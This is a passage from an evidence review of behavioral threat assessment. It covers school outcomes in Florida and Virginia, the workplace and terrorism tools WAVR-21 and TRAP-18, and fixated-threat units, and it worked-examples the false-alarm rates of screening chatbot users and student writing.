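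| Meeting with parents | 45% |
| Referral for mental health services | 33% |
| Closer monitoring | 20% |
| Conflict resolution | 9% |
| Out-of-school suspension | 26% |
| In-school suspension | 14.7% |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 5.2% |
| Expulsion | 2% |

About 90 percent of the students returned to their original school. The more serious the threat, the more likely the student was to be suspended or expelled. Racial differences in these punishments were small among students who had an assessment. Police charges were uncommon.

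A quarter of the students in the table served an out-of-school suspension, which looks high given that teams had judged only 18 percent of the threats to be substantive. In the first year of data, a pilot sample of 1,102 cases, 190 of the 288 suspended students had made a transient threat or no threat at all. Some of them may have broken other rules, and a brief suspension can be a reasonable punishment for frightening a classmate. Still, these cases show that students can be punished even when a team finds no serious threat. In Virginia, the suspension rate after an assessment was higher, at 43 percent.

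Schools reported whether recommended services took place in only 8,753 cases, and in those cases 96 percent of the services did. Maeng, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?*, reexamined the Florida data and found that the services varied with the seriousness of the threat, the student's race and whether the student had a disability. Schools used restorative practices, which ask a student to repair the harm done, in 24 percent of cases. The study does not show whether these services helped the students.

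### How many threats led to an attack

Maeng reports that Florida students carried out 843 (5.9 percent) of the 14,365 threats for which schools had recorded whether the student attempted the threat. In another 6.4 percent, someone averted an attempt. Thirty-three of the threats carried out, or 0.23 percent of the 14,365, caused a serious injury, meaning a broken bone or a hospital stay. Schools had not recorded whether the student attempted the threat in the other 8,770 of the 23,135 cases.

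*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,533 attacks in 14,126 Florida cases, or 10.9 percent. This is nearly twice Maeng's rate, probably because it includes averted attempts. Maeng's averted and completed attempts add up to about 12 percent, and Daviess treats the 10.9 percent as attempted violence. A newer study of 166 CSTAG schools in five states also put attempts at about 10 percent. Staff or others averted 57 of the 234 attempts, and seven of the attempts caused a serious injury.

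Most of these attacks were fights. Florida instructed schools, on its reporting form, to count a threat as carried out if anyone was assaulted, however mildly. The figures therefore provide a good deal of evidence about schoolyard violence but very little about planned shootings.

They also give some evidence that teams' classifications help predict which threats students will attempt. In Kerere and colleagues' Florida data, students attempted about 30 percent of the very serious threats and 33 percent of the serious ones, but only 7 percent of the transient ones. In the five-state study, the corresponding figures were 29, 22 and 8 percent. The gap may be somewhat inflated, though, because the schools reported both the classification and the outcome. A team that already knew about a fight when it filled in the form might have been more inclined to call the threat substantive.

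Classification is also less consistent than the decision tree suggests. In a study of 844 Virginia cases, researchers gave 148 written case descriptions to more than one rater. The raters agreed on whether the threat was transient or substantive 70 percent of the time. Their kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect. The raters had only the write-ups and not the school team's interviews, so teams may agree more often. But anyone who has to make the same distinction from text alone may be similarly inconsistent.

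### What happens to the students later

In *How prevalent are adverse academic outcomes following a school threat assessment?*, Maeng, Winter and colleagues (2025) found that 2,287 students who had undergone threat assessments at 202 Florida high schools failed state tests less often than the general student population and dropped out at a similar rate. Students who had made substantive threats did worse than the other assessed students. The study was designed to address critics' worry that threat assessment marks a student as dangerous and so damages the rest of their time at school.

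This is mildly reassuring, since students' academic performance does not seem to collapse after an assessment. It doesn't show that the assessment helped. The general student population is a poor comparison because students who make threats differ from it in many ways, and nobody knows how these students would have done without an assessment.

A smaller study that Daviess describes used a more suitable comparison group, students who had served an out-of-school suspension without a threat assessment. Of those students, 75 percent graduated, compared with 83 percent of students who had been assessed. Among the assessed students, 93 percent of those who had made transient threats graduated, but only 76 percent of those who had made serious threats did, about the same rate as the suspended students. The overall advantage thus seems to come from the students with transient threats, who may have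 been in less trouble to begin with.

### How closely schools follow the method

A method can work in a trial and fail in ordinary use because schools carry out only part of it. Evaluators use the term "implementation fidelity" for how closely a school follows the method as designed. In the 2012 trial, the researchers scored each trained school on whether its staff attended the training, held meetings, completed the forms and used the model. Schools with higher scores gave more counseling and fewer long suspensions.

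Cornell, Konold and colleagues (2026), in *School team fidelity in behavioral threat assessment*, have since developed an 11-item fidelity scale and tested it on 584 team members from 314 CSTAG schools. Teams with higher scores were more likely to believe that they prevented violence and helped students, and their schools excluded fewer students. The finding about exclusion is more informative than the one about beliefs, because people who report that their team follows the rules will often also report that it does good work.

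The statewide studies suggest that many schools don't carry out threat assessment as designed. In Virginia, 24 percent of schools conducted no formal threat assessment in 2017–18, and 13 percent of teams never met. Only 53 percent of high school staff knew that their school had a threat assessment process, and staff who don't know about the team are unlikely to report anything to it.

Florida had similar trouble. In a 2021 survey of district safety specialists, 54 percent reported a moderate or serious need for more time to conduct assessments, and 61 percent reported that level of need in providing follow-up help to students. Two large districts had not finished training their staff when the 2021–22 data came in, and they had about 23 percent of the students in the study. One reported unusually few cases and the other unusually many. Maeng reran the main discipline analyses without these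 two districts and got much the same results.

Maeng notes that evaluations published in 2023 pointed to comparable difficulties with training and implementation in Texas. Daviess describes a 2013 case in which a Colorado high school student killed a classmate and himself after a team had rated him a "low-level risk." The team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan lacked adequate follow-up.

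Nearly every American public school had a threat assessment team or an equivalent by the 2024–25 school year, according to Campus Safety's *97% of Schools Have Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management Teams* (2026). The figure comes from the survey of principals by Diliberti and colleagues, who found much more variation in what the teams do. Only 30 percent of schools had a highly standardized process for reviewing cases, and fewer than half trained their team every year. Training gaps were worst in urban and high-poverty schools. Schools in states that had required or encouraged the method early were more likely to have regular meetings and written procedures, perhaps because they had earlier access to funding and training.

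The principals reported less crime, violence and self-harm, and more than three-quarters said they rarely or never suspended or expelled students referred to the team. Their answers about discipline are hard to reconcile with the suspension rates of 26 percent in Florida and 43 percent in Virginia, unless practice has changed a great deal or principals used "rarely" to include fairly frequent suspensions. Their impressions are also weak evidence because few of their schools analyze their own data systematically. The US Secret Service, which sponsored the survey and worked on it with RAND researchers, also promotes threat assessment.

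### Why no trial will settle the question of shootings

The original purpose of threat assessment in schools was to prevent shootings, but a trial is nearly useless for testing whether it does, because they are so rare. Cornell's figure of 22 schools with a shooting homicide in 2024 works out to one in every 5,909 schools. At that rate, a shooting homicide would occur among the 20 untrained schools in the 2012 trial about once every 300 years on average.

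Suppose threat assessment cuts these shootings in half, and researchers could randomly assign half of all 130,000 American schools to use it. In a typical year, there would be about 11 shootings in the schools without it and five or six in the schools with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. By a rough calculation, the experiment would need to run for more than four years to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and no government would permit it.

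Maeng accepts this point. The Florida report notes that no student had been killed in a school homicide in Virginia since 1998, and that Florida had had no school homicides since 2018, but says this is not rigorous evidence because there is no control group. Virginia's period without student homicides also began three years before Cornell's team started work on the guidelines.

Fights, however, are common enough to study. To detect a fall in the share of threats carried out from 6 percent to 3 percent, a trial would need roughly 750 students in each group, and somewhat more because students at the same school tend to resemble each other. Florida handled 30 times that many cases in a year. The main obstacle now is that almost all schools already have a team. Researchers could still randomly assign schools to different threat assessment models, or to different amounts of training, and compare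 the number of assaults.

### The dispute over who did the research

Most of the evidence comes from the university where the model originated. *Holding collaboration together*, a study of a different model, cites a systematic review by Ross and colleagues in which 18 of 23 articles on threat assessment in schools concerned some version of the Virginia guidelines. Cornell led or co-wrote much of that work and has a financial interest in CSTAG training, which a private company provides separately from the university.

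There is little research on other models, and it often measures something other than violence. For example, *Protecting Educators*, a review of programs to protect teachers, describes a study of the NETWASS model in 98 German schools. Staff on the trained crisis teams felt safer after the program, but the rest of the staff did not.

The Learning Policy Institute's *Keeping Schools Safe?* sets out the main critique. Its researchers, Jennifer DePaoli and Stacy Loewe, accept that CSTAG schools in the published studies suspended fewer students and provided more counseling, but they are concerned about what happens in other schools. Many studies looked at schools that had received help from expert trainers, which most schools can't count on, and many districts follow no established model. American schools also have about half as many counselors and psychologists as professional associations recommend.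 Without them, a team becomes part of what DePaoli and Loewe call a "hollow system," in which it can identify a troubled student but has little to offer, and may fall back on suspension or the police.

They add that outsiders often cannot check whether this is happening. When they wrote, 20 states required threat assessment, but only seven of those required schools to collect and report data on it, and none required the data to be public.

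The developers have not answered the Institute point by point, but their publications address some of the same concerns, including independence and implementation. Maeng, who led the Florida study, and three of the co-investigators declare no financial interest. The Justice Department approved a plan to protect the study's integrity, and an outside advisory board reviewed the work. The developers largely agree with their critics about implementation, and both statewide reports recommend better training, annual quality checks and fuller data collection.

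Researchers differ more in how much confidence they place in the results. In *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works*, Cornell (2025) tells educators that "we have scientific evidence that it works," and lists the absence of shootings and the rarity of serious injuries among the safety outcomes. A randomized trial and several comparisons support this claim reasonably well for suspensions and counseling, but it goes beyond the data on safety. Maeng's report on the same Florida cases is more careful.

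A finding can be true even if the researcher has a financial interest in it. Schools record suspensions, so a researcher's hopes are less likely to affect suspension data than ratings of how dangerous a student seems. The more serious weakness is that independent researchers have rarely tried to repeat the results, and the California survey suggests they might not always succeed. Cornell is now directing a three-year study, funded by the Justice Department, of fidelity, consistency and long-term outcomes in about 500 schools across six states. It should fill several gaps in the evidence, although it will come from the same research group.

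## What does the evidence from workplaces and other adult settings show?

The school studies mostly concern children and teenagers, and most of the violence in them was fighting. They provide little guidance on, say, a 40-year-old who tells a chatbot that he wants to kill his manager. Employers, universities, counterterrorism agencies and the police units that protect public figures all assess threats by adults, but the evidence on how well they do it is thinner. Most of the studies in these adult settings test whether independent raters agree about a case, or compare known attackers with other people after the fact. The most informative study of outcomes followed 100 people in the United Kingdom and had no control group.

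### How employers handle threats

Unlike a public school, an employer has no duty to keep working with someone who makes a threat. It can dismiss an employee who frightens people and end its involvement the same day.

An employer's team also has different members from a school's. Human resources staff know the employee's record and handle discipline, security staff control access to the building, and lawyers weigh the risk of a lawsuit from a dismissed employee against the risk of one from an injured coworker. A school may have its own counselors and psychologists, but an employer often has to hire an outside expert for harder cases.

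The threat may come from someone the employer has no authority over. *Workplace Assessment of Targeted Violence Risk* (Meloy, White and Hart, 2013) lists current and former employees, employees' rejected partners, customers and stalkers among the attackers. If a receptionist's former husband threatens to come to the office, her employer can't discipline him, but it can change her hours, warn the front desk and call the police.

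In 2011 ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and the Society for Human Resource Management published an American standard on workplace violence. It advises employers to adopt a clear policy, give staff a way to report concerns, and form a threat management team from human resources, security and legal staff. The team screens reports and brings in a qualified violence risk assessor when a case needs one. In 2020 ASIS issued a broader version that also covers attacks in progress. The standard is voluntary and records what experienced practitioners recommend, but that does not show that the recommendations work.

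Workplace threat assessment teams prepare for a very rare event. Meloy and colleagues estimate that targeted attacks killed about 173 people at American workplaces in 2010, roughly a third of all workplace homicides. Robberies and other crimes accounted for most of the rest. Most people who say "I could just kill my boss!" are venting. Large organizations that routinely screen threats usually conclude that the person they assessed has no homicidal intent, though he or she may have other serious problems.

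### The WAVR-21

The WAVR-21, first published in 2007, is a structured professional judgment instrument for workplaces. Its developers chose that format partly because nobody had enough data on workplace attacks to build a scoring formula.

The assessor works through 21 items. The first five are "red flags": motives for violence, homicidal ideas or fantasies, violent intentions and expressed threats, skill with and access to weapons, and planning or preparation for an attack. Other items cover stalking, job problems, extreme attachment to the job, recent losses, anger, depression, paranoia, substance abuse, isolation, past violence and violence against a partner. One item covers the organization's contribution to the problem, and another covers "stabilizers and buffers," which make violence less likely. The last item is the threat's effect on the workplace.

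The manual gives a key question and behavioral signs for each item. The assessor rates each item as absent, present or prominent, notes any recent change, and then considers how the items combine. For example, a jealous husband fixated on his wife at her workplace is more worrying if he is also paranoid and owns a gun. Finally, the assessor judges the risk of workplace violence and the risk of serious physical harm as low, moderate, high or imminent. The full instrument is for mental health professionals, but other team members can use shorter forms.

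To test how well raters agreed with each other, Meloy and colleagues gave them a day of training and then 12 real cases with identifying details removed. The files included personnel records, police reports, mental health reports, and interviews with perpetrators and victims. Eleven raters finished. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What the raters judged | All 11 raters | Five psychologists |
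|---|---|---|
| Number of items present | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Risk of workplace violence | 0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Risk of serious physical harm | 0.57 | 0.65–0.66 |
| The five red flags, separately | 0.53–0.61 | 0.41–0.74 |

The researchers call this fair to good, and it is close to the 0.53 raters reached when classifying Virginia students' threats as transient or substantive. Agreement was poor on eight of the 21 items, including isolation (0.15) and stabilizers and buffers (0.23). The researchers think that the cases were too similar on these items for a proper test and that the files had too little clinical detail. The low figure for buffers is still a concern because the researchers included that item to counter assessors' tendency to overpredict violence.

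The researchers also merged "high" and "imminent" risk into one category for their statistics. Their figures therefore don't show whether raters can agree on when a high risk has become imminent, which is the distinction OpenAI's referral rule depends on.

The study also did not test prediction. The raters received no information about what happened in the 12 cases, and the researchers wrote that the instrument's predictive validity still needed investigation "beyond the testimonials of individual users." Two of the three researchers, Meloy and White, profit from its sale. The seller's page, *WAVR-21*, advertises a third edition for workplaces, campuses and community settings, and reports that numerous Fortune 500 companies use the instrument. Commercial success is poor evidence of accuracy, especially because an employer can go decades without an attack whichever tool it buys. The 2013 study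 also used only workplace cases, and the researchers called for further testing in higher education.

Better studies are difficult but possible. *The Cawood Assessment Grid for Organizational (Workplace) Violence* (Cawood, Scalora and Viñas-Racionero, 2020) reports an initial test of both rater agreement and prediction for a different workplace tool. *A participatory and comprehensive intervention to improve violence prevention* reports a randomized trial in two occupations where staff face violence from clients and patients. The results were mixed for every outcome. The trial tested a program in which work units chose their own preventive measures, so it doesn't show whether a team that assesses individuals would prevent violence.

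### The TRAP-18

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is an instrument for assessing people who might carry out an ideologically motivated attack alone. Meloy developed this one too, and earns income from it. It has eight "proximal warning behaviors," which suggest that an attack may be near, and ten "distal characteristics," which describe the person's longer-term situation. The assessor rates each item as present, absent or unknown. The ratings help set priorities. A case with warning behaviors needs active management, while one with only distal characteristics may need only monitoring.

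In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues had two trained people rate a disguised real case and also tried ChatGPT as a rater. The two people agreed on all eight warning behaviors.

| Warning behavior | What the assessor looks for | Rating in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Absent |
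| Fixation | A growing, harmful preoccupation with a person or cause | Present |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or admiring earlier attackers | Absent |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence that tests one's ability to attack | Absent |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity connected with the target | Absent |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to attack | Present |
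| Last resort | Desperation, or a belief that only violence is left | Absent |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat made to the target or the police | Present |

This man's case illustrates the difference between making a threat and posing one, because he had made threats but the raters found no sign of preparation in his file.

The ten distal characteristics are personal grievance and moral outrage, an ideology that frames them, failure to join an extremist or other group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, creativity and innovation, and a history of criminal violence. The two raters disagreed about two of them. One rater counted the man's four marriages as a failure to form a lasting relationship, and the other did not. They also disagreed about whether sending emails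 and posting on social media amounted to depending on an online community. Their kappa for the ten items was 0.58. Both raters had extensive training and spent at least two and a half hours on the case, so the wording of the items probably caused much of the disagreement.

Other studies disagree about how reliable the TRAP-18 is. Acklin and colleagues cite a 2015 study of terrorists in Europe with a mean kappa of 0.895, but also a 2023 study in which agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.63. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found a similar gap between research and practice for the ERG22+, a tool for extremist offenders in England and Wales. Two experienced researchers reached a kappa of 0.93, but when 33 trained practitioners rated two cases, their kappas were 0.47 and 0.59. Published agreement figures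 may therefore be higher than an ordinary team would achieve.

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of six such tools, published by the end of 2021. Thirteen of the studies concerned the TRAP-18. The pooled correlation across four of these was 0.62 between the number of items present and whether the person had committed extremist violence. Established tools for predicting other kinds of violence or reoffending reach about 0.3 to 0.5.

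This result is probably inflated. In all four studies, the outcome was already known when people were assessed. Three of them used publicly available information, and journalists and investigators look much harder into the lives of people who have killed than into other people's lives. The correlations in the individual studies ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest came from a study of 44 people, only two of whom had been violent. None of the 20 studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did, so none tested prediction.

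The reviewers still think the tools are useful as checklists and for planning help, but not as the only basis for an important security decision. All the participants were adults, so it is even less clear how well the tools would work for a radicalized 15-year-old.

### Units for people fixated on public figures

The United Kingdom set up its Fixated Threat Assessment Centre in 2006 to deal with people who pursue an obsession with a public figure or cause to an irrational degree. Many of them write to politicians or the royal family, or turn up at their homes. *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre* (James, Farnham and Wilson, 2014), written by three of the centre's psychiatrists, describes it as a police unit with full-time staff from the National Health Service.

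The psychiatrists are there because so many of these people are seriously mentally ill. In a study of police files on worrying approaches and messages to the royal family, 84 percent of the people showed evidence of serious mental illness. James and colleagues stress that mental illness is far too common to identify an assassin. But clinicians can treat it. Of 100 consecutive cases at the center, 81 had received psychiatric treatment before. After the center became involved, local services admitted 57 to a hospital, and community teams took on another 26.

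Police and doctors often know different facts about the same person. A psychiatrist may not know that a patient has been writing threatening letters, and the police may not know that the person writing them has stopped treatment. Staff who work in the same office can put these facts together quickly.

In an early evaluation, the center's own staff judged that concern had fallen to a low level in 80 percent of cases. The center later used a more objective measure. In *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment and Management Unit*, James and Farnham (2016) compared police and health records from before and after the intervention for 100 consecutive cases, over periods of 12 months and two years. After the intervention, fewer people sent worrying messages or made problematic approaches, and there were fewer such incidents. Police call-outs and stops also fell.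 The reductions were statistically significant.

This is better evidence than any of the rating studies provide, because it concerns what people did after a real intervention. But it has the same weakness as the Memphis field test. People come to the center's attention at their worst, and some would have calmed down anyway. Time in a hospital could also reduce incidents simply by keeping people away from their targets, although most of the results held whether or not people were compulsorily hospitalized. The study measured messages, approaches and police contacts. Attacks on public figures are too rare for 100 cases to show whether the center prevents them.

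The center's supporters don't claim to know who would have attacked. In *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020) call identifying future attackers a "hopeless task" and aim to help the wider group from which attackers come. Cornell makes the same argument, that prevention doesn't require prediction. This argument can't justify compulsory treatment, which has to be based on the person's illness and present condition.

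Queensland opened the first Australian center in 2013. *Assessing and managing the threat posed by fixated persons in Australia* (Pathe, Lowry and colleagues, 2015) concluded that its first 12 months supported the approach. Victoria followed in 2018 with a center run by police and Forensicare, the state's forensic mental health service. New Zealand's center has handled more than 700 referrals, according to *Liberty or life*, an account by a clinician who works there. Half of the people referred had a psychotic illness, and many had dropped out of treatment or never had any. These figures don't show whether the center makes anyone safer.

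### Dismissal and loss of contact

Meloy and colleagues list job loss among the common sources of targeted workplace violence, along with disputes, accumulated setbacks and rejection by a partner. Dismissed employees are not generally dangerous, however. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in a typical year. Even if former employees had committed every targeted workplace killing in 2010, there would have been fewer than one death per 100,000 job losses. The rate is presumably higher among people who had already alarmed their coworkers, but a list of what attackers had in common can't show how much higher.

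Dismissing an employee who is already a concern takes away their building pass and easy access to coworkers, and sometimes their conduct leaves the employer little choice. But dismissal can also make several WAVR-21 items worse at once. The person suffers a loss, may gain a motive, and loses the routine and friendships that may have been holding them back. This is especially worrying for someone with an extreme attachment to the job. The employer also loses its daily view of the person and most of its influence over them. An account ban can have a similar drawback, as the Tumbler Ridge killer's second ChatGPT account showed.

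For these reasons, practitioners warn employers not to treat dismissal as the end of a case. They often recommend a respectful meeting, continued access to counseling or benefits, and a named person for the former employee to contact. James and colleagues take a similar approach to fixated people they can't compel to accept treatment. Over many months, they build a network around the person that provides some stability and gives early warning if the behavior gets worse.

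This advice is sensible, but it comes mainly from experience with cases, not from comparing dismissed employees who received follow-up with those who didn't. Research on intimate partner homicide offers some indirect support. Cubitt, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Targeting fixated individuals to prevent intimate partner homicide*, report that in about one in three such killings in an Australian study, the perpetrator showed signs of fixation, and that the end of the relationship was the main point of escalation. Losing a job is a different kind of separation, so the comparison is limited. Cubitt and colleagues also warn that contact from the authorities may itself cause a person to escalate, and that any such program needs to plan for that.

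## How many false alarms come with each real threat?

A police visit or a call to a parent can do harm, so it matters how many of the people affected were dangerous. When a system screens a huge group for something very rare, most of the people it flags will be harmless, even if the system is very accurate.

### The calculation

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, sensitivity, and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless people it does not flag.

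In a group of N people with base rate b, bN people are planning harm, and the system flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − b)N people are harmless, and the system wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 minus its specificity. Dividing the real cases flagged by all the people flagged gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

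AI companies have mostly kept their error rates private, according to work by Christakis that Cheon and colleagues cite, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning a serious attack. A classifier catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 planners and about a million harmless people, so about one flag in 1,100 is real.

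Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation. They keep 80 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false ones, which leaves 720 planners among about 10,700 people. The positive predictive value is now roughly 7 percent, about 75 times higher than before, but there are still 14 harmless people for every planner. The company has also missed 280 planners, 100 because the classifier didn't flag them and 180 because the reviewers dismissed them.

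### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Positive predictive value after review | Harmless people per planner | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.7% | 14 | 280 |
| 10,000 planners | 42% | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 100 planners | 0.7% | 139 | 28 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% | 42% | 1.4 | 280 |
| Classifier wrongly flags 1% | 0.7% | 139 | 280 |
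| Classifier catches every planner | 7.4% | 12.5 | 200 |
| Classifier catches half the planners | 3.8% | 25 | 600 |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags | 1.4% | 69 | 280 |
| Reviewers keep every real case | 8.3% | 11 | 100 |

The base rate and the rate of false flags matter most, because a tenfold change in either changes the number of harmless people flagged per planner caught about tenfold. Catching more planners barely improves the positive predictive value, because the classifier already catches 90 percent of them. It is still worth doing, since catching one more planner might prevent an attack.

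The same result is easier to see as odds. Before screening, there is about one planner for every million harmless users. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a planner as a harmless person (90 percent against 0.1 percent), and the reviewers are 80 times as likely to keep a real case as a false one. Multiplying these two figures, called likelihood ratios, gives 72,000, which turns odds of one to a million into about one to 14. For half of the people on the final list to be planners, the combined ratio would have to be about a million.

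A company usually can't improve one number in the table without affecting another. If it makes the classifier stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of harmless users but catches only 60 percent of planners, planners make up 32 percent of the final list. However, the company now misses 520 planners.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the error rate applies to users, as in the example, or to conversations. Suppose the classifier judges each conversation separately and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. If every harmless user has 100 conversations and the errors are unrelated, each user has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag, and the number of people wrongly flagged rises from one million to roughly 95 million. A published error rate would therefore mean little unless the company also explained what it had counted.

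OpenAI's process appears to be less permissive than the one in the example, since the company made only a little over 200 police referrals in a quarter.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 7 percent figure depends on reviewers wrongly keeping only 1 percent of the false flags they see. A company could easily underestimate this error rate by testing its reviewers on a random sample of harmless conversations, most of which would be about recipes or homework. The classifier's false flags are harder to judge because they are the harmless conversations that look most like threats, such as revenge fantasies and scenes from thrillers. If reviewers wrongly keep 10 percent of those, the final list includes about 100,000 harmless people, and its positive predictive value falls to 0.7 percent.

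In the worst case, the review clears none of the one million people the classifier wrongly flagged. Reviewers who would misjudge 1 percent of all harmless users would misjudge about 10 million people, and those 10 million could include everyone wrongly flagged.

Overlap among the missed cases has a smaller, slightly favorable effect. If the reviewers would miss the same 100 planners as the classifier, plus 100 others, they dismiss only 100 of the 900 real cases they see, and 800 reach the final list. But reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't catch anyone the classifier missed.

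In practice, the software and its human reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Gaggle, a company whose software scans students' school email accounts and documents, trains its models on about 45 million items that its own reviewers have labeled as concerning or irrelevant. The software learns to imitate the people who will check its work, so it will often misjudge the same passages they do. Gaggle (2021) also told three US senators that schools do not send it information about specific students. Its labels therefore record what reviewers thought of a passage, not what the student turned out to be doing.

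A second stage adds more when it has different evidence from the first, such as the interviews that school teams conduct.

### How well Florida's teams predicted attacks

School data make it possible to run the calculation on real judgments. For 14,345 cases in the Florida study, Maeng reports how the team classified the threat and whether the student attempted to carry it out. Here, a substantive classification can count as the flag and an attempted attack as the event, whether or not someone stopped it.

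| Team's classification | Attempted | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 938 | 1,783 |
| Transient or no threat | 812 | 10,812 |

When teams classified a student's threat as substantive, the student attempted an attack about 34 percent of the time, or about two false alarms for each real threat. That ratio is much better than the invented chatbot's, although the teams were much worse than its classifier at telling real threats from the rest. They flagged 54 percent of the cases that led to an attempt and 14 percent of those that didn't, for a likelihood ratio of just under 4.

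The teams did better because they started with a much higher base rate. Someone had already reported each of these students, and 12 percent of them attempted an attack, usually a fight. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of one in a million, a flagged person would have about a four in a million chance of being a real case.

Serious injuries were much rarer than attempts. Of the 695 threats in this group that teams called very serious, 87 led to an attack, and schools recorded a serious injury in four of those attacks, or 0.6 percent of the 695 threats. However, schools left out injury data for many attacks, and Maeng's breakdown covers only 43 of these 87. Even if the other 44 had all caused serious injuries, the figure would be about 7 percent.

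Of the 33 serious injuries that schools recorded statewide, 29 came from cases classified below the highest category. This doesn't necessarily mean that teams misclassified those cases, because they base the category partly on what the student threatened to do, and a fistfight can break a bone even when nobody threatened to kill anyone.

When an event is this rare, a high success rate is little evidence that a method works. The National Academies' *K-12 Behavioral Threat Assessment Efficacy and Implementation Evaluation Research* (2024) reports Cornell's statement that 99 percent of threats in schools using CSTAG caused no serious injuries. A school that ignored every threat might report a similar figure. In the chatbot example, a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999 percent of users.

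The Florida records also contain errors. Teams had classified 376 of the attacks that students carried out as transient or no threat, but some of these may not be real misses. Of the 312 classified as transient, 138 came from a single district, and Maeng suspects that some schools counted a fight that took place before the assessment and then correctly judged that another was unlikely.

### When the response changes the outcome

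Even perfect records would not show a team's true error rate, because teams try to stop the attacks they predict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students would attack someone if nobody stepped in. A team flags 300 students, including 90 of these 100, so 30 percent of its flags are correct (its positive predictive value) and it flags 90 percent of the would-be attackers (its sensitivity). The team then helps the flagged students, which stops 80 percent of the 90 from attacking. The other 18 still attack someone, as do the 10 whom the team missed.

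A researcher who counts the attacks afterward will calculate a positive predictive value of 6 percent and a sensitivity of 64 percent. A second team with the same judgment but no ability to help anyone would see all 100 attacks happen, and would look much more accurate. Intervention can also make a team look more accurate than it is, if a harsh response provokes an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

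There may be some sign of this in Florida. Students tried to carry out very serious threats about as often as serious ones, but 63 percent of the attempts were stopped in very serious cases, compared with 46 percent in serious cases. The closer supervision that follows a very serious classification may explain the gap. It can't fully explain which attempts were stopped, though, since 56 percent were also stopped in transient cases.

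A case that ends quietly therefore can't be labeled either way. Companies that sell monitoring software to schools have a commercial reason to count it as a success. Gaggle, one such company, claimed to have saved 1,408 lives in one year. According to Education Week (2021), that figure was based on reports from school districts, flagged content containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. Counting every such plan as a life saved assumes that each student would have died without the alert. GoGuardian, another large vendor, claims in a brochure to have protected 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020.

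A claim from a survey that Gaggle commissioned in 2022 is easier to check. According to Gaggle's *Guardian Angel Or Big Brother?*, school staff who used such software estimated that over two years it had prevented a median of one suicide for every 200 students. Across the roughly 50 million students in American public schools, that rate would mean 250,000 suicides prevented in two years. According to Gaggle's letter to the senators, a little over 6,000 people aged 12 to 24 die by suicide each year. The staff may well have helped many troubled students, but most of those students cannot have been about to die.

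Researchers could get around the problem in several imperfect ways. The most practical is to check whether people pose a threat at first contact, before any response has had time to work. Assessors who don't know how strongly the software flagged a person could look for a weapon, a written plan or visits to the target. This would show how many of those flagged were posing a threat, though not how many would have gone on to cause harm.

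Researchers could also randomly assign responses in borderline cases where nobody knows which response is better. For example, half of the users might see a list of support services, and the other half would also get a message from a counselor. It would be indefensible to withhold help for a trial from someone who has a gun and has chosen a date for an attack. The trial would also have to measure something more common than attacks, such as further threats.

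Researchers could also use court records, with strict privacy protections, to follow users whom OpenAI banned without a referral under its old criteria but would refer under its new ones. The comparison would be imperfect because the ban itself may have affected what those users did.

Finding missed cases requires a different method. In the chatbot example, the classifier overlooks one planner for every 10 million unflagged users, so a random sample of any practical size would probably contain none. It is much easier to start with people known to have carried out attacks, such as the Tumbler Ridge killer, and check whether the system had flagged them. This method can estimate sensitivity, but not the number of false alarms.

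Some research of this general kind has already used school monitoring data. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, a tool then in more than 2,600 school districts, to look at what came before suicidal behavior. But Bark alerts schools and parents, whose responses may have changed some of the outcomes there too.

### Software that scans students' writing

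School monitoring software is the closest precedent for scanning chats because it also uses AI to scan writing on a large scale, without waiting for anyone to report a concern. It covers self-harm, drugs, bullying and nudity as well as violence, so its overall figures don't measure how well it predicts attacks.

The best public count of false alarms comes from an Associated Press analysis of school district records in Lawrence, Kansas (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Gaggle's software alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. One student said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." Officials called in students from a photography class over suspected nudity, but the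 students' own backup copies showed that the software was wrong.

The remaining third were alerts that officials thought merited attention, which could include a student who was using drugs or being bullied. The share involving someone who would have seriously hurt another person must be smaller, and nobody has measured it. However, school officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

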